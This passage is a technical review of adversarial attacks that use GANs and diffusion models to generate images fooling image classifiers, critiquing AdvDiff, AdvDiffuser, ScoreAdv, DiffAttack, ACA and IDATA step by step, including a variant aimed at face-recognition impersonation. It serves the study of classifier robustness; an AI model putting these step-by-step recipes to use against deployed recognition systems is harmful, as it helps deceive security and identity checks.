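Most of these attacks used small or specialised datasets: digits, house numbers, clothing, faces, churches and towers, or a dozen categories from LSUN. Dunn and colleagues' retrained ImageNet generator was an exception. One reason was the difficulty of training GANs. Zhao and colleagues report that training was brittle and that they had to balance the sizes of their networks carefully to avoid collapse. But Song and colleagues chose digits and gender because crowd workers can label them with less ambiguity than clothing or the objects in CIFAR-10, and Dunn and colleagues concentrated on MNIST because its classifiers were the hardest to fool. The narrow datasets are therefore weak evidence that GANs couldn't have supported attacks on more varied images.

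The attacks also all intervened before the image was generated. Some changed a latent vector, some changed StyleGAN's style and noise inputs, and others changed the generator's weights, but the generator then produced the whole image in one pass. Song's optional pixel noise was added after that pass, and it was too weak to redraw a malformed digit. A search could take hundreds of steps, but each step generated the image again from the beginning. If the result was broken or showed the wrong class, no later stage of generation could correct it.

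## Why does a small change to a GAN's latent vector spoil or relabel the image?

When an attacker alters a GAN's latent vector, the generator sometimes returns a malformed image or a good image of the wrong class. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *AdvDiff* that GANs are prone to both faults, and they offer this as a reason to attack with diffusion models. They write that a generator trains on latent vectors $z$ from a normal distribution, never on vectors shifted along the gradient of a classifier's loss, so it hasn't learned to make good images from shifted vectors. They also infer from the low dimension of GAN latent spaces that GANs are "extremely sensitive" to $z$. Injecting the classifier's gradient is therefore likely to produce distorted or flipped-label images, which can still count towards the attack success rate.

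Their experiments compare complete GAN-based attacks with complete diffusion-based attacks, so they can't separate the effects of the training distribution, the number of dimensions and the sensitivity to small latent changes. The criticism of GANs is more convincing for some of these causes than for others.

### Does the altered vector leave the training distribution?

Almost every latent vector a generator receives is new, so it can't be enough that the attacker's vector is new. The vector would have to be unusual, and its length gives a simple check. If a latent vector has 128 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, its squared length averages 128, so its length is usually close to $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$, give or take 0.7. Adding or subtracting 0.1 at random in every coordinate raises the squared length by 1.28 on average, which takes the length from 11.31 to 11.37.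 Even if every coordinate moves 0.1 away from zero, the length reaches only about 12.2, and roughly one ordinary vector in ten is longer than that.

Song and colleagues set their margin in latent space at 0.1 for digits, 0.01 for house numbers, and 0.001 or 0.1 for faces. Vectors inside the margin have ordinary lengths, so the criticism that the search uses unusual vectors is weak there. But the penalty for leaving the margin is an average over coordinates, so the search can move far along one of them while adding little to the loss. With 128 coordinates and $\lambda_1 = 100$, pushing a single coordinate 5 units past the margin adds 3.9 to the loss. The total loss still falls if that move multiplies the probability of the attack class by more than 50. The criticism is stronger when there is no penalty, because nothing then keeps the search near ordinary vectors.

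Experiments with short and long moves are consistent with this. In *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), small perturbations of one latent vector hardly changed the images from ProGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN. *LT-GAN* (2020) tested longer moves in BigGAN, a large class-conditional GAN trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Moving latent vectors along directions that control zoom, brightness or position distorted the images at the extremes. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) found a direction in ProGAN's latent space that changes a face's gender. Moves near the border between the genders worked well, but more than about 5 units from it, the face no longer resembled the original person. Fewer than one in a million random latent vectors lie that far from the border.

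Image quality also varies among unaltered latent vectors. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, known as hubs, are near neighbours of many others. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring and Exploiting Hubness Priors for High-Quality GAN Latent Sampling*, drew 10,000 latent vectors and counted, for each one, how many others had it among their five nearest neighbours. Vectors with a count of at least 50 almost always gave good StyleGAN2 images, while those with a count of 0 or 1 almost always gave poor ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that hubs lie where sampling is densest and so get more training.

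Dai and colleagues cite this study for the sensitivity of GANs, but it doesn't measure what happens when a latent vector changes, and it attributes the hubs to high dimensionality, not low. It fits better with their claim that some vectors are poorly trained, though the support is limited because the poor images came from ordinary random draws. A short move also wouldn't take a vector out of a well-trained neighbourhood. In 128 dimensions, two random vectors are typically 16 units apart, while a shift of 0.1 in every coordinate moves a vector only 1.1 units.

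In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) added a constant of up to 7 to every coordinate of StyleGAN2's latent vector $z$, which barely affected the quality of the faces. This is weak evidence that StyleGAN2 tolerates large shifts, because recent StyleGANs rescale every latent vector to the same length, and the researchers also moved each intermediate vector halfway to the average. This second step, called truncation, reduces variety to improve quality. They then searched for a shift of each $z$ that would make the image's Inception features as different as possible from those of a real photograph. Without truncation, these shifts caused visible artifacts and raised the FID from 2.65 to 31.68, but the faces still looked good with mild truncation.

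So a shift in a chosen direction can damage an image in ways that a large shift in an arbitrary direction doesn't. But this search directly rewarded images that didn't look like real photographs, which an attack on a classifier doesn't do. The search also had no limit on the size of the shift.

### Do few dimensions make a GAN fragile?

A small latent space could plausibly make a GAN sensitive, because fitting the same variety of images into fewer coordinates means each coordinate must control more. In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023) trained GANs with latent spaces of 2 to 128 dimensions. Precision fell sharply with too few dimensions, but it stopped improving beyond a threshold that depended on the dataset.

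Issenhuth and colleagues also used a GAN with five latent dimensions to generate a synthetic version of CIFAR-10, so five dimensions should be enough to describe these images. New GANs trained on them levelled off at the same precision as GANs trained on the real ones. The researchers conclude that a mismatch in dimension between the latent space and the data matters less than the difficulty of covering separate groups of images with one continuous generator.

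Extra latent dimensions help the attacker. If each of 128 coordinates moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the vector moves only about 0.1 along any given direction. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change to suit a particular direction, the vector moves about 0.9 along it, or about 1.8 with 512 coordinates. Song and colleagues argue that their attack works for the same reason, because when the classifier's score is roughly linear in $z$, the change the attacker can cause grows with the number of latent coordinates.

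A small change to a latent vector can relabel the image by moving the vector across a border between attributes. Shen and colleagues, whose study Dai and colleagues also cite for sensitivity, found that for each of five attributes, including gender and age, a flat border through the latent space separated faces with the attribute from those without it. The gender border classified 84% of random faces correctly. Half of all random vectors lie within 0.67 of any flat border through the origin, regardless of the number of dimensions. In ProGAN's 512 dimensions, a well-aimed shift of 0.1 per coordinate would therefore move about nine faces in ten across such a border.

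That supports the warning about flipped labels, at least for a generator that doesn't take gender as an input, but not the explanation for it, because the small shift reaches the border only when it is combined across many coordinates. Shen and colleagues also found that attributes changed gradually along these lines, which is hard to reconcile with extreme sensitivity.

### Why a generator must be steep somewhere

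*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which Dai and colleagues don't cite, offers a better argument for sensitivity. Suppose the real images fall into separate groups, with almost nothing in between. The latent vectors form a single cloud with no gaps, and the generator is continuous, so a path through latent space from one group to another must also produce images between them. In the paper's minimal example, the only real data are the numbers −2 and +2. The ideal generator jumps from one to the other, but a continuous network can't, so it also outputs numbers in between unless it produces only one of the two values.

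Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, turned this into a theorem about steepness. The Lipschitz constant of a generator $g$, written $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$, is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|$$

for every pair of latent vectors. It is the generator's steepness at its steepest point. Now choose any region $A$ of image space. Let $p$ be the share of generated images inside it, and let $b$ be the density of generated images along its border, meaning the share in a thin strip just outside $A$ divided by the strip's width. Then

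$$\mathrm{Lip}(g)\; b \;\ge\; \varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. If half the images lie in $A$, the right-hand side is about 0.4. To keep the border nearly empty, the generator must then be very steep.

The theorem assumes that $z$ has a standard normal distribution and that $g$ is a fixed function with a finite Lipschitz constant, which ordinary neural networks have. Neither the number of latent dimensions nor the number of pixels appears in the theorem.

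For two equally large Gaussian clusters with centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ and spread $\sigma$, a generator that reproduces them exactly must satisfy

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g) \ge \sigma \exp\left(\frac{\|m_2 - m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

For data that are single numbers, half clustered around −1 and half around +1, each with a spread of 0.25, the bound is $0.25\,e^{8}$, or about 745. It rises very fast as the clusters tighten, from 3.7 at a spread of 0.5 to about 54,000 at a spread of 0.2.

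In one dimension, the least steep generator that exactly reproduces the data matches ranks, so the median $z$ becomes the median output, and so on. Moving $z$ from −0.1 to 0.1 moves the output from about −0.65 to +0.65, from one cluster to the other. Moving $z$ by the same amount from 1.0 to 1.2 shifts the output by only about 0.07, roughly a twentieth as far. Most random vectors lie where the output changes slowly.

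A trained network is unlikely to reach a steepness of 745. If its steepness can't exceed 5 and it gives both clusters equal weight, at least 8% of its outputs must fall between −0.5 and +0.5, where only 2.3% of the data lie. Salmona and colleagues trained GANs on clusters of this kind and moved them further apart. The GANs' Lipschitz constants soon fell far short of the bound, so they couldn't match the data. When a common stabilising technique held the steepness to 1, the GAN produced only one of the two clusters. With looser limits it began to produce both but became less stable. (Diffusion models did better on the same data.)

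The theorem guarantees either a steep place somewhere in the latent space or a poor match to the data, but it doesn't imply that a typical vector is near a steep place. The theorem also matters only if real images form separate groups, which Salmona and colleagues regard as an open question. They suggest that GANs' success on celebrity faces may be a sign that faces aren't divided this way. Handwritten 3s and 7s were less clearly separated than the artificial clusters they tested, and the GAN did better on the digits.

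### The argument that the classifier errs first

Song and colleagues' argument that the classifier is likelier than the generator to make the mistake rests on their Proposition 1. It concerns a random matrix $W$ with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than $K$ in absolute value. If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the average change per output is at most

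$$\epsilon K \left(4\sqrt{\frac{m^2 \ln 2 + m \ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + m\right).$$

The bound is lower when there are fewer inputs or more outputs. A generator turns a short vector into thousands of pixel values, while a classifier turns thousands of pixel values into a few scores, so the generator has the lower bound. To apply this to neural networks, Song and colleagues replace each network with its matrix of derivatives at a point and assume that the matrix's entries, too, are bounded and independent. They call the assumptions strong and say they haven't proved the nonlinear case.

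The proposition's bound is too loose to be useful, because its last term alone contributes $\epsilon K m$. Each output is a sum of $m$ products, none of which changes by more than $\epsilon K$, so no output can change by more than $\epsilon K m$, whatever the matrix. The proposition adds a positive amount to this limit, which makes its bound weaker than one that already holds.

Assuming that the entries average zero would repair the proof, because its last term would then vanish. For a generator with 128 inputs and 784 outputs, the bound at 99% probability would be about $16\epsilon K$, well below the automatic limit of $128\epsilon K$. For a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the bound would be no better than the automatic limit. This comparison favours the generator, but it assumes that $K$ is the same for both networks and covers only upper limits, not actual changes.

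There is no reason to expect that. For a generator, $K$ is the largest derivative of any pixel with respect to any latent coordinate. In the one-dimensional example, $K$ is the steepness, which has to reach 745. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke appear and disappear together.

The average change per pixel is also a poor measure of whether an image has kept its class. Adding a bar of 20 pixels can turn a 1 into a 7 while changing less than 3% of a 28 by 28 image. Song's human labels support the conclusion for most digits, though not for 1s, but the proposition doesn't explain why it holds for those digits.

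### What lies in the steep regions

In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020), Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues added tiny random changes to latent vectors in trained GANs and ranked the images by how far they moved. The images that moved most, those from the steepest regions, included digits halfway between a 0 and a 6 and shoes with unrealistic shapes. Discarding the steepest 20% of digits raised precision, the share that fall within the region of real digits, from 91.2% to 93.3%. By these figures, about 17% of the discarded digits fell outside that region, compared with 7% of those that remained. Steep regions are therefore more likely to produce bad images, but steepness is only part of the explanation, since about three in five of the bad digits came from elsewhere.

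Issenhuth and colleagues studied how GANs divide the latent space among classes. When there are no more than $d+1$ equally common classes in $d$ dimensions, the division with the smallest boundary between classes gives each class a flat-sided cone with its tip at the origin. The better GANs came closer to this arrangement. They also drew straight lines between latent vectors of the same class and checked whether the class stayed the same along the way. It did 98.7% of the time for digits, 75% to 84% for CIFAR-10, and only about 40% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The classifier that labeled the images was right on just 62% of real CIFAR-100 images, so some of the class changes there may be classifier errors.

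The latent space of a GAN trained on digits has large regions where the digit stays the same, with narrow borders between them. The total border grows with the number of classes. Tanielian and colleagues prove that the best possible precision falls towards zero as the number of separate groups grows, if the generator keeps covering the groups and its steepness stays fixed.

An attack may tend to move $z$ toward these borders. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to $z$ by multiplying the gradient at the pixels by the generator's derivatives, so the gradient with respect to $z$ tends to be largest where the generator is steepest. That could explain why attacked images look worse than random ones even when $z$ has moved very little. This is an inference, because neither study ran an attack and checked where the search ended.

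### Distorted image or flipped label?

The digit and CIFAR results above come from generators that don't receive a class. Song's attack uses a class-conditional generator $g(z, y)$, which changes what lies across a steep region. If the earlier clusters at −1 and +1 are two classes, a generator that receives the class doesn't have to jump between them. For the upper class it can output $1 + 0.25z$, which has a steepness of 0.25 everywhere instead of 745 at the worst point. The attacker would have to push $z$ down to −4 just to reach the midpoint between the classes.

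Conditioning on class doesn't help when a single class consists of separate groups of images. Tanielian and colleagues ranked BigGAN's images within each ImageNet class by steepness, meaning how fast the image changes as the latent vector changes, and found most of the malformed images at the steep end. Discarding steep images worked better than truncation for varied classes such as "bubble", but truncation worked better for simpler ones such as "parachute". In a varied class, a small latent change can turn one kind of bubble picture into another, or stop in between and produce an image of nothing recognizable. Steepness therefore explains distortion and sudden jumps within a class, but neither of these is a change of label.

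A label can flip only if some latent vectors make the generator draw the attack class instead of the requested one. Suppose that 1% of random vectors do this, and that they all lie beyond a flat border 2.33 units from the origin. With 128 coordinates, shifting each one by 0.1 in the right direction brings the vector about 0.9 units closer to the border. The attacker can then reach the defective region from nearly 8% of starting points, compared with the 1% that already lie there. In the one-dimensional example, the generator's steepness must still be at least 50.

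The classifier's gradient can also point across the border between classes, because the images on the other side really show the attack class. Song's search discards starting points that fail, so against an accurate classifier, images whose true class has changed can make up far more than 8% of the images the attacker keeps.

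## How do diffusion attacks use the classifier's gradient during sampling?

Most diffusion attacks apply the classifier's gradient while the image is still partly noise, then continue denoising. The best-known attacks leave the diffusion model's weights unchanged. Some run PGD between denoising steps, and others add a small guidance term to each step. A third group turns a photograph partly into noise, adjusts the noisy version and denoises it.

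### PGD between the denoising steps

Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser* (2023), alternate denoising with PGD. Their attack needs white-box access and is untargeted. To make an image of class $y$ from scratch, it works like this:

1. Draw random noise $x_T$.
2. Take one denoising step with $y$ as the requested class, and call the result $z_0$.
3. Run the target classifier on the current image. If it outputs any class other than $y$, go to step 5.
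4. Take one PGD step that raises the classifier's loss on $y$, pull the result back to within a distance $r_t$ of $z_0$, and return to step 3. Stop after $I$ PGD steps.
5. Pass the result to the next denoising step, and continue until the image is finished.

The distance $r_t$ is a fixed fraction of the noise scale at that step, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, so it shrinks as the image nears completion. The denoiser is meant to remove the conspicuous part of each perturbation and leave enough to fool the classifier.

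The paper gives the PGD step as

$$z_{i+1} = \Pi_{z_0,\, r_t}\big(z_i + \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{z_i} L(f(z_i), y)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ projects into a ball measured by the $L_2$ norm. Unlike the usual PGD step, this one has no step size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the sign vector is about 55 units long, while the radius of the ball is below 1. Taken literally, every step overshoots and the projection brings it back to the surface of the ball. On CIFAR-10, where $I = 1$, the perturbation then always has length $r_t$, and every pixel value moves by the same amount. On ImageNet, where $I = 25$, each PGD step almost completely replaces the one before it.

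Early in the reverse process, the classifier receives something close to pure noise and, with 1,000 ImageNet classes, will rarely happen to output $y$. The test in step 3 then ends the loop before the first PGD step. PGD therefore probably changes the image mostly late in the process, once the picture looks enough like $y$ for the classifier to recognise it. From then on, PGD keeps changing the classifier's answer, and the denoiser counteracts this by restoring features of $y$.

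The attack can also start from a reference photograph. It first runs Grad-CAM, a method that uses a classifier's gradients to find the regions of a picture that support a given class. This yields a mask $m$ with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel. After each round of PGD, the attack blends the result $z_I$ with a copy of the photograph that has the same amount of noise:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1} + (1-m) \odot z_I.$$

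The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn, the dog comes mostly from the photograph and the lawn mostly from the attacked generation. The copy has no noise left at the last step, so a pixel with weight 1 ends up exactly as it was in the photograph. But the mask comes from the target classifier, so if that classifier recognises dogs partly by the grass around them, the mask preserves some of the lawn and lets the attack change parts of the dog.

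### Steering a diffusion model towards a class

Diffusion models already had a way to use a classifier's gradient before anyone attacked with them. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021 to make a model draw a chosen class. It rests on Bayes' rule, which for a noisy image $x_t$ gives

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

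The first term on the right points towards more plausible images of any kind. The diffusion model already estimates it, because its noise prediction is this gradient multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The other term points towards images that a classifier would assign to $y$. In practice, each denoising step computes its usual mean $\mu_\theta$ and then shifts it:

$$\hat\mu = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + s\,\sigma_t^2\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t).$$

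Here $p_\phi$ is the helper classifier, and the scale $s$ sets how strongly its gradient steers sampling. Dhariwal and Nichol trained this classifier on noisy images so it could recognise a class at every stage of sampling.

Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed later the same year, needs no helper. They trained one diffusion model to predict noise both with and without a class label. At each step the model makes both predictions, $e_y$ with the label and $e_\varnothing$ without it, and exaggerates the difference:

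$$\tilde e = e_y + w\,(e_y - e_\varnothing).$$

Suppose the model predicts noise of 0.5 for one pixel value without the label and 0.6 with it. With $w = 2$, the step uses 0.8. The difference between the predictions replaces a classifier's gradient, since an image is good evidence for $y$ when it is much more likely given $y$ than in general. Each step requires two network evaluations.

### AdvDiff

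Dai and colleagues combine the two kinds of guidance in AdvDiff. Classifier-free guidance pulls the image towards the requested class $y$. A second term, in the form of classifier guidance, pulls it towards the attack class $y_a$, but the helper is now the target classifier $f$. Write $v(x) = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ for its gradient, where $p_f$ is the probability that $f$ gives a class. The algorithm is:

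1. Draw random noise $x_T$.
2. Take one denoising step with classifier-free guidance towards $y$, which gives $x_{t-1}$.
3. Add the adversarial guidance:
$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, v(x_{t-1}).$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image $x_0$ is finished. Keep it if the classifier outputs $y_a$.
5. Shift the starting noise with the gradient at the finished image, then go back to step 2:
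$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\, v(x_0).$$

Steps 2 to 5 run $N$ times. In the last formula, $\bar\sigma_T$ is the noise level (close to 1) at the start of the reverse process, and $a$ is a separate scale. Dai and colleagues derive both updates from Bayes' rule, with approximations.

AdvDiffuser's PGD step moves every pixel equally far, while AdvDiff's update in step 3 moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The gradient of $\log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ also shrinks as the classifier becomes confident in $y_a$, so AdvDiff's guidance weakens once it has worked, without a stopping test. Dai and colleagues compare pictures of a mushroom and find that AdvDiff's changes follow the mushroom's outline, while AdvDiffuser's alter its texture. This conflicts with Chen, Gao and colleagues' description of their own AdvDiffuser perturbations as "shape-specific", but Dai and colleagues used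 their own reimplementation of AdvDiffuser.

AdvDiff can also run an untargeted attack by following $-\nabla \log p_f(y \mid x)$ instead of the gradient for $y_a$. The two kinds of guidance then conflict, because one raises the probability of $y$ and the other lowers it. Dai and colleagues found that the untargeted version transferred better to other classifiers but produced worse images.

For ImageNet, they used a latent diffusion model with the DDIM sampler and these settings: 200 denoising steps, $N = 5$, $s = 0.7$ and $a = 0.5$. DDIM adds no fresh noise, so $\sigma_t = 0$ and the formula in step 3 would do nothing. The DDIM version of AdvDiff changes the noise prediction instead:

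$$\hat e = \tilde e - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; v(x_t).$$

The sampler removes the predicted noise from the image, so subtracting the classifier's gradient from the prediction moves the image in the gradient's direction. The published algorithm leaves out a decoding step. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed grid, but a ResNet-50 classifies pictures, so the grid must be decoded into a picture before the classifier can produce a gradient.

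### Why the early steps do little

Dai and colleagues found that adversarial guidance is ineffective early in the reverse process, when the image is still mostly noise and the classifier can't recognize its content. In the DDPM schedule, the reverse process counts down from step 1,000. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.96 at step 500, 0.58 at step 200 and 0.17 at step 50. An ordinary classifier is trained on clean photographs, so for most of the process its gradient mainly reflects the noise.

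The factor $\sigma_t^2$ makes this worse. In a DDPM it is roughly $\beta_t$, which falls from 0.02 at the start of the reverse process to about 0.001 by $t = 50$. The formula therefore gives the gradient the most weight when the classifier is least reliable. Hundreds of later denoising steps can then remove whatever the early guidance adds.

An appendix to AdvDiff lists a range of (0, 0.2] for ImageNet and (0, 0.5] for MNIST, which apparently means guidance was active only in the last fifth of sampling for ImageNet, or 40 of the 200 steps, and in the last half for MNIST. Dai and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier to make the early steps useful. A classifier trained on noisy images would give better gradients in those steps, but it would not be the target classifier, so the attack would depend partly on the two networks making the same mistakes.

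Starting the classifier guidance late in sampling may help preserve the image's class. Diffusion models tend to settle the layout of a picture in the early steps and the fine details in the later ones, so guidance that starts after a mushroom has its shape is less likely to turn it into something else.

### Shifting the starting noise

The update to $x_T$ can affect the whole image, including its layout, but it relies on a crude shortcut. Computing how the starting noise affects the classifier's output would require backpropagating through all 200 denoising steps. AdvDiff instead takes the gradient at the finished image, $x_0$, and adds it directly to $x_T$, which is possible because the two have the same shape. This assumes that a change that would fool the classifier when made to the finished image will also help when made to the starting noise.

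Dai and colleagues report that a larger $N$ raises the success rate, but this is weak evidence for the assumption. The algorithm keeps an image if any of the $N$ runs succeeds, so extra runs would help even if the shifts to the noise were random. A comparison with random shifts of the same size would separate the effect of the chosen shifts from the effect of extra runs.

Both kinds of guidance fail when the scale is too large. At $s = 10$, about fourteen times the ImageNet setting, AdvDiff produced images with noisy textures. At $a = 10$, twenty times the setting, the whole image could come out noisy. Dai and colleagues attribute the second failure to the gradient disturbing the distribution of the starting noise. The diffusion model learned to denoise Gaussian noise, and adding a large gradient makes that noise a different kind of input. They raise the same objection to GAN attacks. More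 runs at smaller scales can have a similar effect, so they keep the number of runs, $N$, small.

### ScoreAdv

*ScoreAdv* combines AdvDiff's guidance with a mask like AdvDiffuser's. It uses the same adversarial term and the same kind of update to the starting noise as AdvDiff, with scales of 0.3 and 0.8. It takes 1,000 denoising steps and repeats the process three times. It applies the adversarial term only in a final stretch of the steps. Lengthening that stretch raised the success rate but could make the images worse.

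If the attacker supplies a reference photograph, ScoreAdv blends it in at every step using the same formula as AdvDiffuser. The mask comes from ScoreCAM, which needs no gradients. ScoreCAM takes each channel of one of the classifier's layers, uses it to black out part of the photograph, and measures the classifier's score for the class on the result. Channels that keep the important parts visible get more weight in the final mask. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so one mask can take about 2,000 classifier runs. The published algorithm recomputes the mask at every denoising step, but computing it once would be enough because it depends only on the photograph.

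In the paper's algorithm, the attack adds the gradient to the old starting noise, as AdvDiff does, but in the text it first adds noise to the finished image and then adds the gradient. After 1,000 steps of noising, almost nothing of the image is left, so the version in the text would start the next run from practically new noise and carry over only the gradient.

ScoreAdv also has a version for face recognition, in which the attacker wants a system to match the generated face to a particular person. The attack uses the diffusion model's noise prediction to estimate the finished face, as the DDIM sampler does at each step, and computes the recognition system's gradient on that estimate instead of on the noisy image. The estimate is closer to the clean pictures the system was trained on. This method needs no separate classifier, but it only partly solves the problem of the early steps, because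 early estimates are blurry.

### Starting from a photograph

The inversion attacks begin with a real photograph, and their results are edits. Most of them first apply DDIM inversion, in which one step is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{x_{t-1} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

This is the DDIM sampling step solved for $x_t$. An exact inversion needs the network's noise prediction $\epsilon$ at $x_t$, but $x_t$ is the image being solved for. *DIA* (2025) explains that the usual solution is to use the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ instead, assuming the two are about the same. The errors add up over the steps, so the result only approximately regenerates the photograph.

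Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, built their attack, DiffAttack, on this procedure. It is a black-box attack that relies on transfer, so the gradient comes from a substitute classifier. The steps are:

1. Encode the photograph with Stable Diffusion's encoder, and apply 5 inversion steps out of a 20-step schedule.
2. Denoise the resulting grid for the same 5 steps, with the name of the object as the prompt, and decode it.
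3. Run the substitute classifier on the picture and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate the loss through the classifier, the decoder and all 5 denoising steps, and adjust the noisy grid.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30 iterations.

The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + 10{,}000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the substitute classifier's prediction moves away from the correct class. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}}$ is meant to fool Stable Diffusion too. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers link each word of the prompt to regions of the image, and the word "dog" normally links to the dog. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}}$ is the variance of the word's attention map across the image, so lowering it spreads the attention evenly and breaks the link. Chen, Chen and colleagues hoped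 that a change that confuses both models would also fool a third model.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$ preserves the content. Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers capture the picture's layout by comparing its regions with one another. The loss penalises any difference between these comparisons and those for an unaltered copy of the noisy grid. Before the attack, the method also tunes the prompt-free half of classifier-free guidance so that the unaltered grid reproduces the photograph well.

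With too few inversion steps, the grid is still so close to the photograph that the attack has little room to change anything, but with too many, each change passes through more denoising steps and can distort the picture. In one test without the structure loss, going from 5 inversion steps to 10 raised the FID from 66.7 to 97.9. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore stay near the end of the reverse process, where the layout is already in place and the model fills in details.

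Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, published a similar method days later. They criticise earlier attacks for choosing in advance which content may change, such as colour or texture, and their Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) is free to vary many kinds of content. ACA is also built on Stable Diffusion. Its steps are:

1. Map the photograph to a noisy grid by DDIM inversion.
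2. Denoise and decode the grid, and run a substitute classifier on the picture.
3. Take a PGD step on the grid to raise the classifier's loss, and repeat.

Alotaibi and Ahmed class ACA as PGD on diffusion latents. ACA applies PGD to the noisy latent grid before denoising begins, so its gradient must account for how a change to the grid will affect the finished picture. AdvDiffuser instead applies PGD to the image between denoising steps, and its gradient goes back only as far as the current image.

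Computing the gradient through the whole sampling process takes a lot of memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values at every denoising step. *SCA* (2024), a later inversion attack, reports that the full gradient doesn't fit in memory, so it uses an estimate. It also observes that a slight change to the noisy grid can greatly alter the finished picture. Dai and colleagues made much the same complaint about GANs. *SCA* partly blames inexact inversion, which makes it hard to find the right grid for the photograph.

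### Exact inversion

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, deal with both problems by making every step exactly reversible. They adapt EDICT, a 2023 method for editing photographs. It denoises two copies of the image grid, $z_t$ and $z'_t$, that take turns supplying the input for the noise prediction:

$$u = a_t z_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z'_t), \qquad u' = a_t z'_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(u).$$

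Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers from the noise schedule. Reversing the step starts from $u$ and $u'$. Since $u$ is known, the network can compute $\epsilon_\theta(u)$ again, and subtracting it gives $z'_t$. With $z'_t$ known, the same calculation gives $z_t$. Unlike DDIM inversion, this never requires guessing the network's prediction at an unknown image. After each update, the method mixes the two copies slightly, which is also reversible.

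The attack then runs as follows:

1. Encode the photograph, duplicate the grid, and apply 20 exact inversion steps out of a 50-step schedule.
2. Add a perturbation $\delta$ to the coarse structure of both noisy grids.
3. Denoise both grids, decode them, and run a substitute classifier on the two pictures.
4. Update $\delta$ with a sign step of size 0.01 that also takes earlier gradients into account. The loss rewards errors by the classifier and penalises the LPIPS distance from the photograph.
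5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 iterations, and keep the picture from the first copy.

In step 2, a wavelet transform replaces each block of two by two grid cells with one average and three differences. The attack changes only the averages. Pan and colleagues found that the averages carry the overall shapes, while changes to the differences produce fine, noise-like artefacts. The restriction makes the images look closer to the original but slightly reduces transferability. In their ablation, adding it to the reversible steps lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%.

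Reversibility saves memory because the computer can recalculate each intermediate grid during backpropagation instead of storing it. Peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes, with almost no change in the success rate. The memory needed for denoising also no longer grows with the number of steps, so the attack can start from a noisier grid than DiffAttack does. However, it requires extra computation, since every step evaluates the network twice and the backward pass repeats some of those evaluations.

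### What each attack costs

The table gives the main differences for the ImageNet settings. One denoising step counts once, even if it needs two network evaluations.

| Attack | Where the gradient enters | What keeps the content fixed | Denoising and inversion steps | Classifier gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | Half-finished image | Requested class, small ball, optional mask | 400 | Up to 10,000 |
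| AdvDiff | Half-finished image and starting noise | Requested class | 1,000 | About 200 |
| ScoreAdv | Half-finished image and starting noise | Requested class, optional mask | 3,000 | Up to about 3,000 |
| DiffAttack | Partly noised photograph | Few inversion steps, self-attention loss | 155 | 30 |
| IDATA | Coarse part of a partly noised photograph | Coarse changes only, LPIPS loss | 420 | 40 |

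The gradient count for AdvDiff assumes guidance is active only in the last 40 steps of each run. If guidance were active throughout, the attack would need about 1,000 classifier gradients. AdvDiffuser's stopping test should keep its gradient count well below the maximum.

The first three attacks can work from scratch, in which case only the diffusion model ties the image to the requested class $y$. Song's GAN attack could use a second classifier to check that the image still shows $y$, but none of these three does. However, the diffusion model receives $y$ at every step and can repair some of the damage from the attack. The inversion attacks use losses that compare the image with a photograph.

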